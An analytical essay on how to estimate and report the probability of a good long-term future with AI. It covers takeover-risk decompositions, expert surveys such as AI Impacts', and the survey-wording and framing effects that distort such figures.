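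If h is 5% instead of zero, takeover contributes another 0.25 × 0.05, or 1.25 points, and the chance of an extremely good future rises to about 16%. This small change matters more for priorities than for the headline figure. Removing a point of takeover risk now replaces a 5% chance of a good future with a 20% chance, so it adds only 0.15 points, a quarter less than before. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that people can also try to raise h, perhaps through the same actions that raise g. On Neyman's figures, each point added to h raises the chance of an extremely good future by 0.25 points.

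It's hard to know what value h should have. Neyman has separately asked whether a world created by a misaligned AI "rounds to zero" in value, and people disagreed even about the sign. One person thought such a world somewhat worse than no spacefaring civilisation from Earth, since aliens might otherwise use the resources, but much better than nobody ever using them. Another thought the expected value was probably negative, partly because of the weight they give to suffering. h is a probability and can't be negative, so a takeover that fills the universe with suffering lowers P(good) no more than one that leaves it empty.

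The standard for "good" also affects h. Christiano's 2023 estimates imply that in about half of AI takeovers, most humans would survive. h would therefore be about 50% if "good" only meant that most people survive, but it could be tiny if "good" meant a near-best future.

### One headline and opposite views

Someone who thinks takeover is 70% likely, and that a good outcome is 50% likely without it, also gets 15% (0.30 × 0.50). If h is zero, a 15% chance of a good outcome is compatible with any takeover risk from 0 to 85%. In the table below, Neyman's figures come from his post, except for the values of h, and the other two people are invented.

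| Forecaster | d | g | h | Takeover without a good outcome | No takeover, but not good | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 25% | 20% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Neyman, with a small h | 25% | 20% | 5% | 23.75% | 60% | 16.25% |
| Fears takeover | 70% | 50% | 0% | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Hopeful without takeover | 25% | 80% | 0% | 25% | 15% | 60% |

The person who fears takeover gives the same 15% chance of a good outcome as Neyman but has different priorities. For that person, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.50 points, while raising g by one point raises it by only 0.30. If both published only the 15%, readers couldn't tell that they disagreed.

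Forecasters who give the same probability of doom can disagree just as much about the chance of a good future. Neyman and the hopeful forecaster both put the probability of takeover at 25%, but one of them thinks a good future is four times as likely as the other does. A lower risk of doom can even come with a lower expected value. *Supplement*, a companion piece to the Better Futures series, considers three combinations of the chance that humanity survives and the share of the best feasible value it achieves if it does. Multiplying the two gives an expected value of 32.5% of the best for a 65% chance and a 50% share, 4.75% for 95% and 5%, and 0.99% for 99% and 1%.

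These calculations are only as good as the estimate of g, which has to describe the worlds that avoid takeover. If takeover is likely, those worlds may be unusual. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of someone who thinks current policies would probably lead to extinction. If humanity survives anyway, something has probably disrupted those policies on a large scale. So the person in the table who fears takeover can't estimate g by imagining today's institutions without a takeover.

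Whatever helps humanity avoid takeover may also help it do well afterwards. Moorhouse and Attubato (2026), in *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, expect survival and flourishing to go together because competent civilisations are better at both. Suppose our civilisation is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If it is competent, it has a 90% chance of avoiding takeover and then a 40% chance of a good outcome. If it is incompetent, it has a 60% chance of avoiding takeover and no chance of a good outcome. Averaging the two cases gives a 75% chance of avoiding takeover and a 20% chance of a good outcome afterwards, which multiply to 15%. But the true chance of a good outcome is half of 0.90 × 0.40, or 18%, because a civilisation that avoids takeover is more likely to be competent. The chance of a good outcome if takeover is avoided, g, is therefore 24% rather than 20%.

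### Several bad totals from one person

The bad total itself can vary, as Christiano's overlapping estimates from 2023 show. His 22% for takeover includes a 7% chance that the AI systems humans build don't take over, but build smarter ones that eventually do. He thought almost all of the takeover risk fell within ten years of powerful AI, the period that his other estimates cover, so the totals can be divided into parts that don't overlap:

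| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die | 11% |
| Takeover, but most humans survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% |
| No takeover or mass death, but humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Subtracting each of Christiano's totals from 100% gives an 85% chance that AI systems built by humans don't take over, a 78% chance of no takeover at all, an 80% chance that most humans don't die in that period, and a 54% chance that humanity hasn't ruined its future. In the formula, d is the 22% chance of takeover. Outcomes that Christiano considered irreversibly bad make up 24 of the remaining 78 percentage points, so g can be at most 54/78, or about 69%, under any standard that doesn't count them as good.

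Futurism, a technology news site, reported Christiano's remark on the podcast *Bankless* that there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Subtracting that from 100% leaves an 80 to 90% chance of other outcomes, which could still include a permanent dystopia. He said he wrote his more detailed breakdown largely because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he quoted on a podcast.

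Even the 54% isn't the probability of a good outcome. After someone charted the estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected to treating "good future" and "irreversibly messed up future" as the only possibilities. The commenter imagined a gamble with a 10% chance of lasting utopia and a 90% chance of a thousand years under a monstrous dictator, after which the gamble repeats. The chance of still not reaching utopia after fifty tries is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The long-run future is almost certainly utopian, so nothing is irreversibly ruined, but nobody should rush into a gamble that will probably begin with a thousand years of tyranny.

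Forecasters may also doubt that their categories cover every outcome. A commenter on Christiano's post assigned 31% to doom, 36% to things being fine, and 33% to futures that don't fit any of the commenter's categories very well. Subtracting the doom figure from 100% would give a 69% chance of a good outcome, nearly double the commenter's 36%.

### When subtraction nearly works

Subtraction gives roughly the right answer if almost no probability lies in the middle. The dichotomy that Bostrom suggested would meet that condition, and *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, defines it precisely as Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the value that intelligent life originating from humans could add to the universe is almost certain to be either at or near zero or close to some high value, and nothing people do can move the future outside those two clusters.

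Under Dichotomy, the chance of a good outcome is about one minus the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes every near-worthless future, whether or not AI took over. Neyman gives a 60% chance to futures in which AI doesn't take over but things don't go extremely well. Under Dichotomy, each of these futures would have to be either near-best or near-worthless. The chance of a good outcome is about 75% if nearly all of them are near-best, but stays at 15% if nearly all are near-worthless, because the chance of catastrophe is then about 85%.

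Forethought's *Is Eutopia the Default Outcome?* distinguishes two reasons why g might be high. Many possible futures could be near-best, so that society reaches one without trying, or only a few could be, but society steers towards one of them. MacAskill and Assadi discuss an argument for each, and a third argument that g could be very low.

Bostrom suggested that many good-enough civilisations would approach the best course over time. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilisation able to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough.

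One economic reason to expect this is that people may get less and less satisfaction from each extra unit they spend on themselves, while their satisfaction from doing good grows in proportion to what they spend on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's satisfaction is 100 × ln(x) + 0.01 × y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. The next unit spent on themselves adds 100/x, which falls to 0.01 when x reaches 10,000. Every unit after that adds more satisfaction if they spend it on doing good, so a person with a million units would spend 99% of them that way, even though their moral motive is very weak.

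MacAskill and Assadi reply that selfish wants can also grow without limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies the way people collect stamps. If many people each want to be the richest, their combined demand has no limit either. People who do spend their fortunes on moral aims could be wrong about morality and build endless temples to a god they favour. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded by them.

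A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum defended a limited form of convergence, arguing that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right, rather than something they already believe in, have a reason to pool their evidence. Their views should then grow more alike. This seems plausible, but their futures could be similar without being good, because they could all make the same mistake.

**Bounded value.** Perhaps there is a limit to how good the world can get. One version of this view adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling:

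V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here each v is one individual's wellbeing. If f is the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at 1, a total wellbeing of 3 units gives a value of 0.995. A civilisation ten times larger could add only 0.005. If humanity could easily reach 3 units, nearly every decent future would be near-best and g would be close to 1.

This view fits common intuitions. MacAskill and Assadi find it intuitive that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But the ceiling on value has to be conveniently placed, low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it and high enough that the world isn't near it already. The calculation also changes if it includes everyone in the universe, including past civilisations and aliens. Humanity's contribution might then be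 such a small part of the total that the curve is almost straight over the range humanity can affect, and doubling the contribution would roughly double its value.

Bad futures are harder to fit into the theory. A hell ten times larger than another seems about ten times worse, so value probably has no lower limit to match its upper one. Terrible futures would then be spread over a huge range instead of clustering near zero. MacAskill and Assadi add that about 10²² star systems are within reach, so even a tiny chance of filling them with suffering could outweigh all the good possible under the upper limit, which would make the expected value of humanity's survival negative.

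A forum reader doubted that the future would contain vast numbers of lives worse than death, since people could choose to end them, but made an exception for suffering that someone inflicts as a threat. This doubt assumes that the people suffering have that choice. If they do, the argument about hell is much weaker, but the upper limit still has to be set correctly.

**Extremity of the best.** The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure were the only good, for example, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. Their more precise version of the claim is roughly that the other positive uses likely to occur are on average less than a thousandth as valuable as the near-best ones. If so, even a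 pleasant society that doesn't produce valorium achieves almost nothing by comparison. Neyman's middle outcomes would then fall in the near-worthless cluster.

Almost all possible uses of matter are worthless, but that doesn't show that the likely uses are. Almost all ways of arranging matter also fail to make a car, but General Motors still makes cars because it is trying to. The evidence about likely uses is thin. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences may be far better than the rest. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests a much narrower range. It also isn't obvious that most people would swap ten years at the level of the best moments of their lives for a 0.1% chance of ten years of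 the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic because humans didn't evolve to feel the greatest possible joy.

### Divided futures and divided opinions

MacAskill and Assadi's more general reason for doubting Dichotomy is that different groups may divide up the future. If space settlers can defend a star system against much stronger attackers, each group could keep its original share indefinitely. Some groups might use their share in the best way and others might waste theirs, so the total could be anywhere from almost none to almost all of the possible value.

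*P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that made an earlier attempt to promote a good-outcome figure, considered three outcomes: extinction, a "mediocre" future run by an AI with normal human values, and a utopia run by an AI that maximises total happiness. One reader objected that the mediocre future, with ten billion happy humans around every star, sounded like a big win. Another described an AI that devotes about half of the accessible universe to maximising happiness and the other half to something else. That future would be about half as good as the utopia, but it fit none of the three categories. The post's author agreed that the framework was wrong and proposed replacing the probability of a fully utilitarian AI with the expected weight of utilitarianism in the AI's values.

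The chance of a good outcome also depends on how many groups share the future. Suppose 10,000 groups get equal shares of space, and each has an independent 15% chance of using its share in the best way, while the others achieve nothing. Together they will almost certainly achieve between 14% and 16% of the best possible value, so the chance of a mostly-great future, which needs at least 50%, is practically zero. If one group with the same 15% chance controlled everything, the chance of a mostly-great future would be 15%, although the expected value would be the same. A forum reader used a similar point to defend the focus on extinction, arguing that if there are vast numbers of groups, their differences average out, and the main thing people can change is whether humanity survives long enough to divide up space.

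Uncertainty between theories can also produce an intermediate g. Someone might give a 50% chance to a theory on which every future without takeover is near-best, and a 50% chance to a theory on which only 20% are. Their g should be 60%. With Neyman's 25% takeover risk, that gives a 45% chance of a good outcome, well below the 75% they would get by subtracting the takeover risk from 100%. MacAskill and Assadi concede that this argument is too simple to guide action, because the first theory could deserve more weight if it implied that far more value was at stake. But higher stakes wouldn't make the theory more probable, so the chance of a good outcome would still be 45%.

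A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that these arguments attack a claim Bostrom may never have made. Bostrom had called Maxipok, his advice to maximise the chance of an OK outcome, "at best" a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow, not by whether it is true. The commenter also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, which says that most things that could permanently keep humanity from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of its potential value, so they already count as existential catastrophes. The commenter accepted that a universe shared equally between good and bad uses would be an exception.

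This seems a fair defence of the rule, but it doesn't justify the subtraction. A rule of thumb can be useful despite many exceptions, but each exception makes the subtraction less accurate. If d is 25% and g is 80%, preventing catastrophe may still be sensible general advice, but the chance of a good outcome is 60%, not the 75% that the subtraction gives.

### Two meanings of a 10% chance

Even a correct probability of a good outcome doesn't show how much people can still affect that outcome. The newsletter version of Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* gives the example of a 10% chance that humanity flourishes. Someone who gives that figure could believe that the outcome depends on what people do from now on, with a real 10% chance of success. Or they could be about 90% sure that humanity is effectively doomed to fall short and about 10% sure that success is practically guaranteed.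 They would accept the same betting odds in both cases, but in the second, effort would achieve very little.

Moorhouse and Attubato measure the difference with what they call the hidden-difficulty model. It assumes that there is an objective chance p of success, which one can picture as the fraction of successes if history ran many times from almost the same starting point. It also assumes that a unit of effort changes the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount α whatever p is. The gain in probability from a little more effort, which they call movability, is then

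α × p × (1 − p)

If some effort raises the odds of a good outcome by a tenth, a 50% chance becomes 52.4%, a 10% chance becomes 10.9% and a 1% chance becomes 1.1%. The gain in percentage points is largest near 50% and shrinks to nothing as the chance approaches 0% or 100%.

Someone who doesn't know p has to average the gain over all its possible values. If p̄ is the average of p and Var(p) is its variance, a measure of how widely the possible values spread around that average, then

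expected movability = α × [p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)]

If the speaker is sure that p is 10%, the variance is zero and the expression in brackets is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If p is certainly either 0 or 1, with a 10% chance of being 1, the variance is also 0.09 and the expression is zero. In an intermediate case, p has a 90% chance of being 1% and a 10% chance of being 91%. The average is still 10%, but the expression is about 0.017, so effort would achieve about a fifth as much as it would if p were known to be 10%.

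To apply the model, Moorhouse and Attubato need a distribution for humanity's real chance of flourishing, meaning its chance of reaching a mostly-great future if it survives. They begin with the Jeffreys prior, a U-shaped curve that statisticians use to represent ignorance about a probability. A flat distribution would be too confident, since it makes a chance between 45% and 55% a thousand times as likely as one below 1 in 10,000. They then put much more weight near zero because they suspect that flourishing is very difficult. They also make the distribution somewhat less extreme than they would for a random civilisation, because ours looks as if it could still either flourish or fail to. In their final version, most of the weight is close to zero, perhaps 10% of it is on chances between 10% and 95%, and there is a small bump near 100%.

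With that distribution, the expected movability of flourishing is about 60% lower than if they knew the chance for certain. They expect a smaller reduction for survival, since humanity has more evidence about it. Near misses with nuclear weapons, for instance, suggest that survival isn't guaranteed. The adjustment therefore roughly doubles the estimated value of work on survival relative to work on flourishing.

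Neyman's figures illustrate how much that matters. If a unit of effort has the same effect on the log-odds of avoiding takeover as on the log-odds of an extremely good future without one, effort on g is (1 − g)/d times as valuable as effort on preventing takeover. With Neyman's figures, that ratio is 0.80/0.25, or 3.2. Halving it leaves 1.6, so effort on g is still more valuable. For the person who puts d at 70% and g at 50%, the ratio was already below one, at about 0.7, and halving it strengthens the case for preventing takeover. The halving is based on Moorhouse and Attubato's distributions, which neither Neyman nor the other person has endorsed.

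The possibility that the future is largely predetermined reduces movability less than one might expect. The Jeffreys prior peaks at 0% and 100%, yet it only halves movability compared with a known 50% chance. Moorhouse, who wrote the article's text, was struck by how modest the effect was and considers even a twofold change small next to the other uncertainties. The model also assumes that effort changes the log-odds equally whether a good outcome is likely or very unlikely, and nobody has a way to check that.

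A commenter on the forum copy of *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* thinks the possible outcomes are more clustered than the paper's smooth curves imply. Humanity could stay on Earth for a billion years, build around one star, settle one galaxy or settle many, and these outcomes could differ in scale by up to sixty orders of magnitude. If the commenter is right, a forecaster's estimate of the chance of flourishing depends mostly on which of these levels they require, and it may barely change if they require slightly more or less within the same level.

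## Asking people for the figure without distorting it

People's estimates depend partly on how one asks for them. The simplest way is to name one event and ask how likely it is. Another is to list several outcomes, from wonderful to terrible, and ask people to divide 100% among them. This makes them put a number on the middle outcomes too, so nobody has to guess the chance of a good outcome by subtracting the chance of doom from 100%.

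The research group AI Impacts uses both ways of asking in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It has run the survey four times since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest results. It came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before a lot of progress in AI. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. When asked directly how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave answers with a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%.

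### Five outcomes instead of one

The question that divides up 100% asks respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then say how good or bad its overall effect on humanity will be in the long run, by giving probabilities to five kinds of impact. In the 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe, 2,778 researchers took part and 2,704 answered this question. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives their answers:

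| Long-run impact on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 75% |

On average, the researchers gave a 23% probability to extremely good outcomes, 9% to extremely bad ones, and 68% to the three outcomes in between. Subtracting the 9% from 100% gives 91%, about four times the probability they gave to extremely good outcomes.

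Asking for the probability of a good outcome can also reveal changes that a doom question would miss. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, while their median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reported about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The corresponding mean in a 2023 survey was 27%, though the two surveys covered different groups of people.

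The 23% is the probability of an "extremely good" outcome, not of eutopia. The question defines "extremely good" only by an example, rapid growth in human flourishing, and a few decades of better medicine and rising incomes might qualify. The example at the other end, human extinction, is about as bad as an outcome for humanity can be. The scale is therefore probably not symmetrical, although it looks that way, and some of the 23% may be for futures that Moorhouse and MacAskill would rate far below their thresholds.

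The figures are also conditional on high-level machine intelligence arriving. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey partly because of such assumptions. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from the perspective of people who worry about existential risk (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Asking people to assume something is a legitimate way to get a conditional probability, as long as anyone who quotes the answer repeats the condition. But his refusal also suggests that sceptics may be less willing to answer. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but sceptics and worriers within each group may still have responded at different rates.

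### Several headlines from one survey

The 2023 answers support at least four accurate headlines about how hopeful AI researchers are. Of the researchers, 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. On average, they gave a 52% chance of a good or extremely good outcome. For extremely good outcomes alone, the average was 23% and the median was 10%.

The 68% is the share of respondents who think good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Someone who gives 41% to good outcomes and 40% to bad ones counts the same as someone who is certain of utopia. If every respondent gave 40% to good outcomes, 30% to neutral ones and 30% to bad ones, the share would be 100%, though none of them would think a good outcome more likely than not.

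The same people's answers could also produce an alarming headline, since 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So did 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, which means that about a third of all respondents were optimists who still saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. A newspaper that sorts researchers into optimists and pessimists hides that most of them took both extremes seriously.

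The mean for extremely good outcomes is more than twice the median because some very high answers pull it up, as happened with the doom estimates at the Summit on Existential Security. Means have the advantage of adding up to 100%, since each person's answers do, while medians may not. Suppose three people estimate the chances of good, middling and bad outcomes, and each gives 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. So one can't add the medians of 10% and 25% and report that the typical researcher gives a 35% chance to a good outcome of either kind.

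Medians can also jump or stay the same in misleading ways, because people tend to answer in round numbers. On the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2023, 47% of respondents had given at least 10%, so the median would double if a few more in every hundred moved from 5% to 10%. For extremely bad outcomes, the median stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, even though the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of people giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. An automated trader in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a market on whether that median would exceed 5% in the next survey, suggested that people use 5% as a default for a risk that is small but not negligible.

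Neither a mean nor a median shows how much people disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of researchers' answers to the direct question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. He put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Their agreement therefore isn't a consensus among 241 experts, and asking a chatbot for the figure may count the published surveys twice.

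### Unpacking

In 2023, every participant answered the five-outcome question and one of three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. Grace and colleagues consider the results mostly consistent. The medians for the general direct question and for "extremely bad" were both 5%, but the means were 16.2% and 9%. Some of the gap may come from researchers who don't think disempowerment would be extremely bad. The format could also contribute, because the direct question names one outcome and leaves respondents to think of the others themselves.

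The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for effects like this in 1994, called support theory. They argued that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself, and that a description gains "support" from whatever evidence it brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for one claim and s(B) is the support for its rival, then

judged P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

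Swapping A and B leaves the denominator unchanged, so the judged probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one. If people say 20% when asked about doom, they should say about 80% when asked about its absence.

Listing the parts of an event does. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, which can't both happen, support theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

People rarely think of every case that a broad description covers. "Death from natural causes" brings fewer deaths to mind than "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause", though the two phrases mean the same thing.

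Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's support for doom is 2 and their support for no doom is 8, so they give doom a 20% chance. An interviewer then rewords the question without teaching them anything new about AI. If the new question is about "doom, whether from an AI takeover, an AI-designed pandemic or an automated war", and the list raises the support for doom to 3.5, the answer becomes 3.5/11.5, or 30%. If the interviewer instead lists only ways of avoiding doom, such as a technical solution, a treaty or slow progress, the support for no doom might rise to 12. Doom then gets 2/14, or 14%, and no doom gets 86%. With both lists, the answer is 3.5/15.5, or 23%, close to the original 20%.

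Anyone who wants a high probability of a good outcome can get one by listing many routes to success, as Yudkowsky warns in *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where he lists 15 himself. AI Impacts' question lists two good outcomes and two bad ones, so splitting outcomes into parts should not favour either side. It could still lower the figures for both extremes, since each is listed with four alternatives. A survey that split "extremely bad" into extinction, takeover and dictatorship, but left "extremely good" whole, would probably get a higher probability of doom from the same researchers.

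Naming a cause might raise people's answers. Another of the direct questions in 2023 was about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome in general. Yet 51% of the people who got this question gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those who got the general one. A difference of four points between two random groups could be chance, but the narrower event should have got lower answers.

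Another problem with asking about each route separately is that nothing ensures the answers are consistent. An MIT study published in June 2026 asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of these more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. These probabilities can't be added up, because a single cyberattack could count under several kinds of risk. If each of the 18 were exactly 10% likely, the chance of at least one would be 10% if they always happened together and about 85% if they were independent. "Catastrophe" here also included losses above 100 billion US dollars, so even the correct total would be far from a probability of doom.

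### Long chains of steps

Asking for the probability of each step in a long chain and multiplying the answers tends to have the opposite effect. In the notes to his market, Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy" and says it can make almost any outcome look very improbable.

Suppose a questioner says that a good future needs eight things, including AI that does what its developers intend, no war between great powers, no permanent dictatorship and fair treatment of digital minds. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance and multiplies them gets a 17% chance of a good future. At 90% each the result is 43%, and at 95% it is 66%. Few people can tell by introspection whether they believe 80% or 90% about such things, but choosing 90% makes the answer two and a half times as large. A sceptic about doom can get a low probability of AI takeover the same way, by breaking it into eight requirements.

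Respondents easily forget that the probability of each step has to assume success at all the earlier ones, and the mistake matters most when one cause affects several steps. If four steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of all four is about 6% when they are independent, but it could be as high as 50% when they all depend on whether governments act competently. A list of requirements may also include some that aren't necessary. For instance, humanity might recover from a war between great powers and still do well.

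Some outcomes need many things to go right, and a detailed story can feel more likely than its steps allow. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is therefore a useful check on an estimate someone has already made. If a person's direct answer is 50% and the multiplication gives 17%, they should look for steps where they were too cautious or a requirement they had overlooked. Publishing the 17% without that comparison would present an effect of the number of steps as the person's belief about the future.

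### Odds and percentages

Even with one question and no list, the format of the answer can greatly change people's estimates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) estimated risks to humanity. The median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. FRI also surveyed the public. A reader commenting on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a passage in the full report in which members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages.

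A drop of that size would turn 5% into one in 20 million. The reader thought percentages lead people to pick a number between 1 and 99, and asked whether experts' high estimates of AI risk could have the same cause. An FRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the effect's size had surprised the team. The employee added that it was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most of the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader accepted this but pointed out that a drop of only three orders of magnitude would still transform the debate.

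Another commenter suspected that the many very unlikely events offered as examples influenced people's answers more than the odds format did. They proposed showing some people percentages with examples such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and showing others odds with familiar examples such as a coin flip or the roll of a die. If the examples are responsible, the people answering in percentages should now give the lower estimates. Until someone runs such an experiment, it seems safest to conclude that the public has no stable estimate of the probability of extinction.

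The format's effect on a good-outcome figure depends on how the author gets the figure. An author who subtracts the public's extinction estimate from 100% would report 95% or 99.999995%, depending on the format. These look alike in a headline, even though the risks differ by a factor of a million. A direct estimate of a good outcome is probably less sensitive to the format if it lies between 20% and 80%, where people are used to percentages. But a demanding standard such as eutopia could easily get answers below 1%, where the format would matter again.

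### Polls about attitudes

Most polls about the future of AI don't ask for probabilities. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey reported by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good long-term effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

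Pew's 56% is the share of experts who expect AI to have a positive effect, so reporting it as "experts give AI a 56% chance of going well" confuses the share of people who hold a view with the probability they give it. Each of those experts might be 51% sure or 95% sure. They could also expect a positive effect while believing in a serious risk, like the optimists in AI Impacts' survey. In the Cybernews poll, about 64% of the researchers found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, so at least a tenth of the sample must have held that view and also expected a good long-term effect. The gap between Pew's experts and the public shows a large difference in attitude, but not how far apart they are on the probability of any particular future.

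Verbal scales cause similar trouble in polls about doom. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was "somewhat likely" or "very likely" to destroy humanity. One person may call a 10% risk of extinction "somewhat likely" because it is so much higher than it should be, while another may use the phrase only for risks above 50%. The answer also depends on what the pollster asks about. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

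This confusion can arise even in surveys that collect numbers. The FRI's panel of AI experts considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and *Introducing LEAP* says the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A reader argued that this wording misreported the answers by treating them as probabilities. Anyone quoting a percentage from a survey should check the exact question first.

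### Questions that would work better

A better survey would start by asking for the chance that high-level machine intelligence exists by some date, such as 2100. It would then ask respondents to suppose that it does, and to divide 100% among a few descriptions of the world in, for example, 2200:

- Humanity has died out, or AI systems have lasting control of the future against human wishes.
- Most people live worse than people did in 2026.
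- Most people live at least as well as people did in 2026, but the world doesn't meet the standard in the next line.
- At least 95% of people live free from poverty and war, under governments they can remove.

If more than one line fits a future, respondents should use the earliest. Every future then belongs to exactly one line, and there are two lines on each side. The last line is descriptive, so people who disagree about utopia can still forecast it. Follow-up questions can cover how much of the first line is extinction, or how much of the last is a future that the respondent would call close to the best possible. These should come only after people have divided up the 100%, so that naming the parts of a line doesn't inflate the probability they give it.

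Respondents should make the same division assuming that high-level machine intelligence doesn't arrive by 2100. The overall chance of the good outcome is the average of its two figures, weighted by how likely each assumption is. Each respondent should see the result and be able to revise it.

The survey could also measure some of the distortions it causes. A random half of the sample could first answer a yes-or-no question about the last line, to see how much the other three lines change the answer. Some respondents could see the first line split into extinction and takeover. Anyone who gives a line less than 1% should also see the number as odds and be able to correct it. If the organisers show examples of other probabilities, they should range from a coin flip to a lightning strike.

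The organisers should report the means for all four lines first, because they add up to 100%. They should also report the share of respondents who gave the good outcome less than 10% and the share who gave it more than 50%, since a mean of 30% could come from everyone saying 30% or from a group split between 5% and 90%.

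## Stating the same figure as a gain or as a loss

If the only two possibilities are that humanity survives AI and that everyone dies, "an 80% chance of survival" and "a 20% chance of death" report the same forecast. Choosing between them is equivalence framing, which changes the wording but not the facts. In an example from Druckman (2001), describing a policy against a disease as saving lives or as losing them can change people's opinions of it. In emphasis framing, two messages stress different facts about the same subject. Druckman's example is that presenting a Ku Klux Klan rally as an issue of free speech or of public safety can change people's opinions of the rally.

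A simple test is whether a listener could calculate one figure from the other. Anyone who hears "a 20% chance of death" can work out the 80% in this example. But nobody could get Neyman's 15% chance of an extremely good future from his 25% chance of AI takeover, since he also gives 60% to futures with neither. Each of his figures has its own equivalent:

| Event | Positive wording | Negative wording |
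|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 75% chance that it doesn't happen | 25% chance that it happens |
| Extremely good future | 15% chance that humanity gets one | 85% chance that humanity falls short of one |

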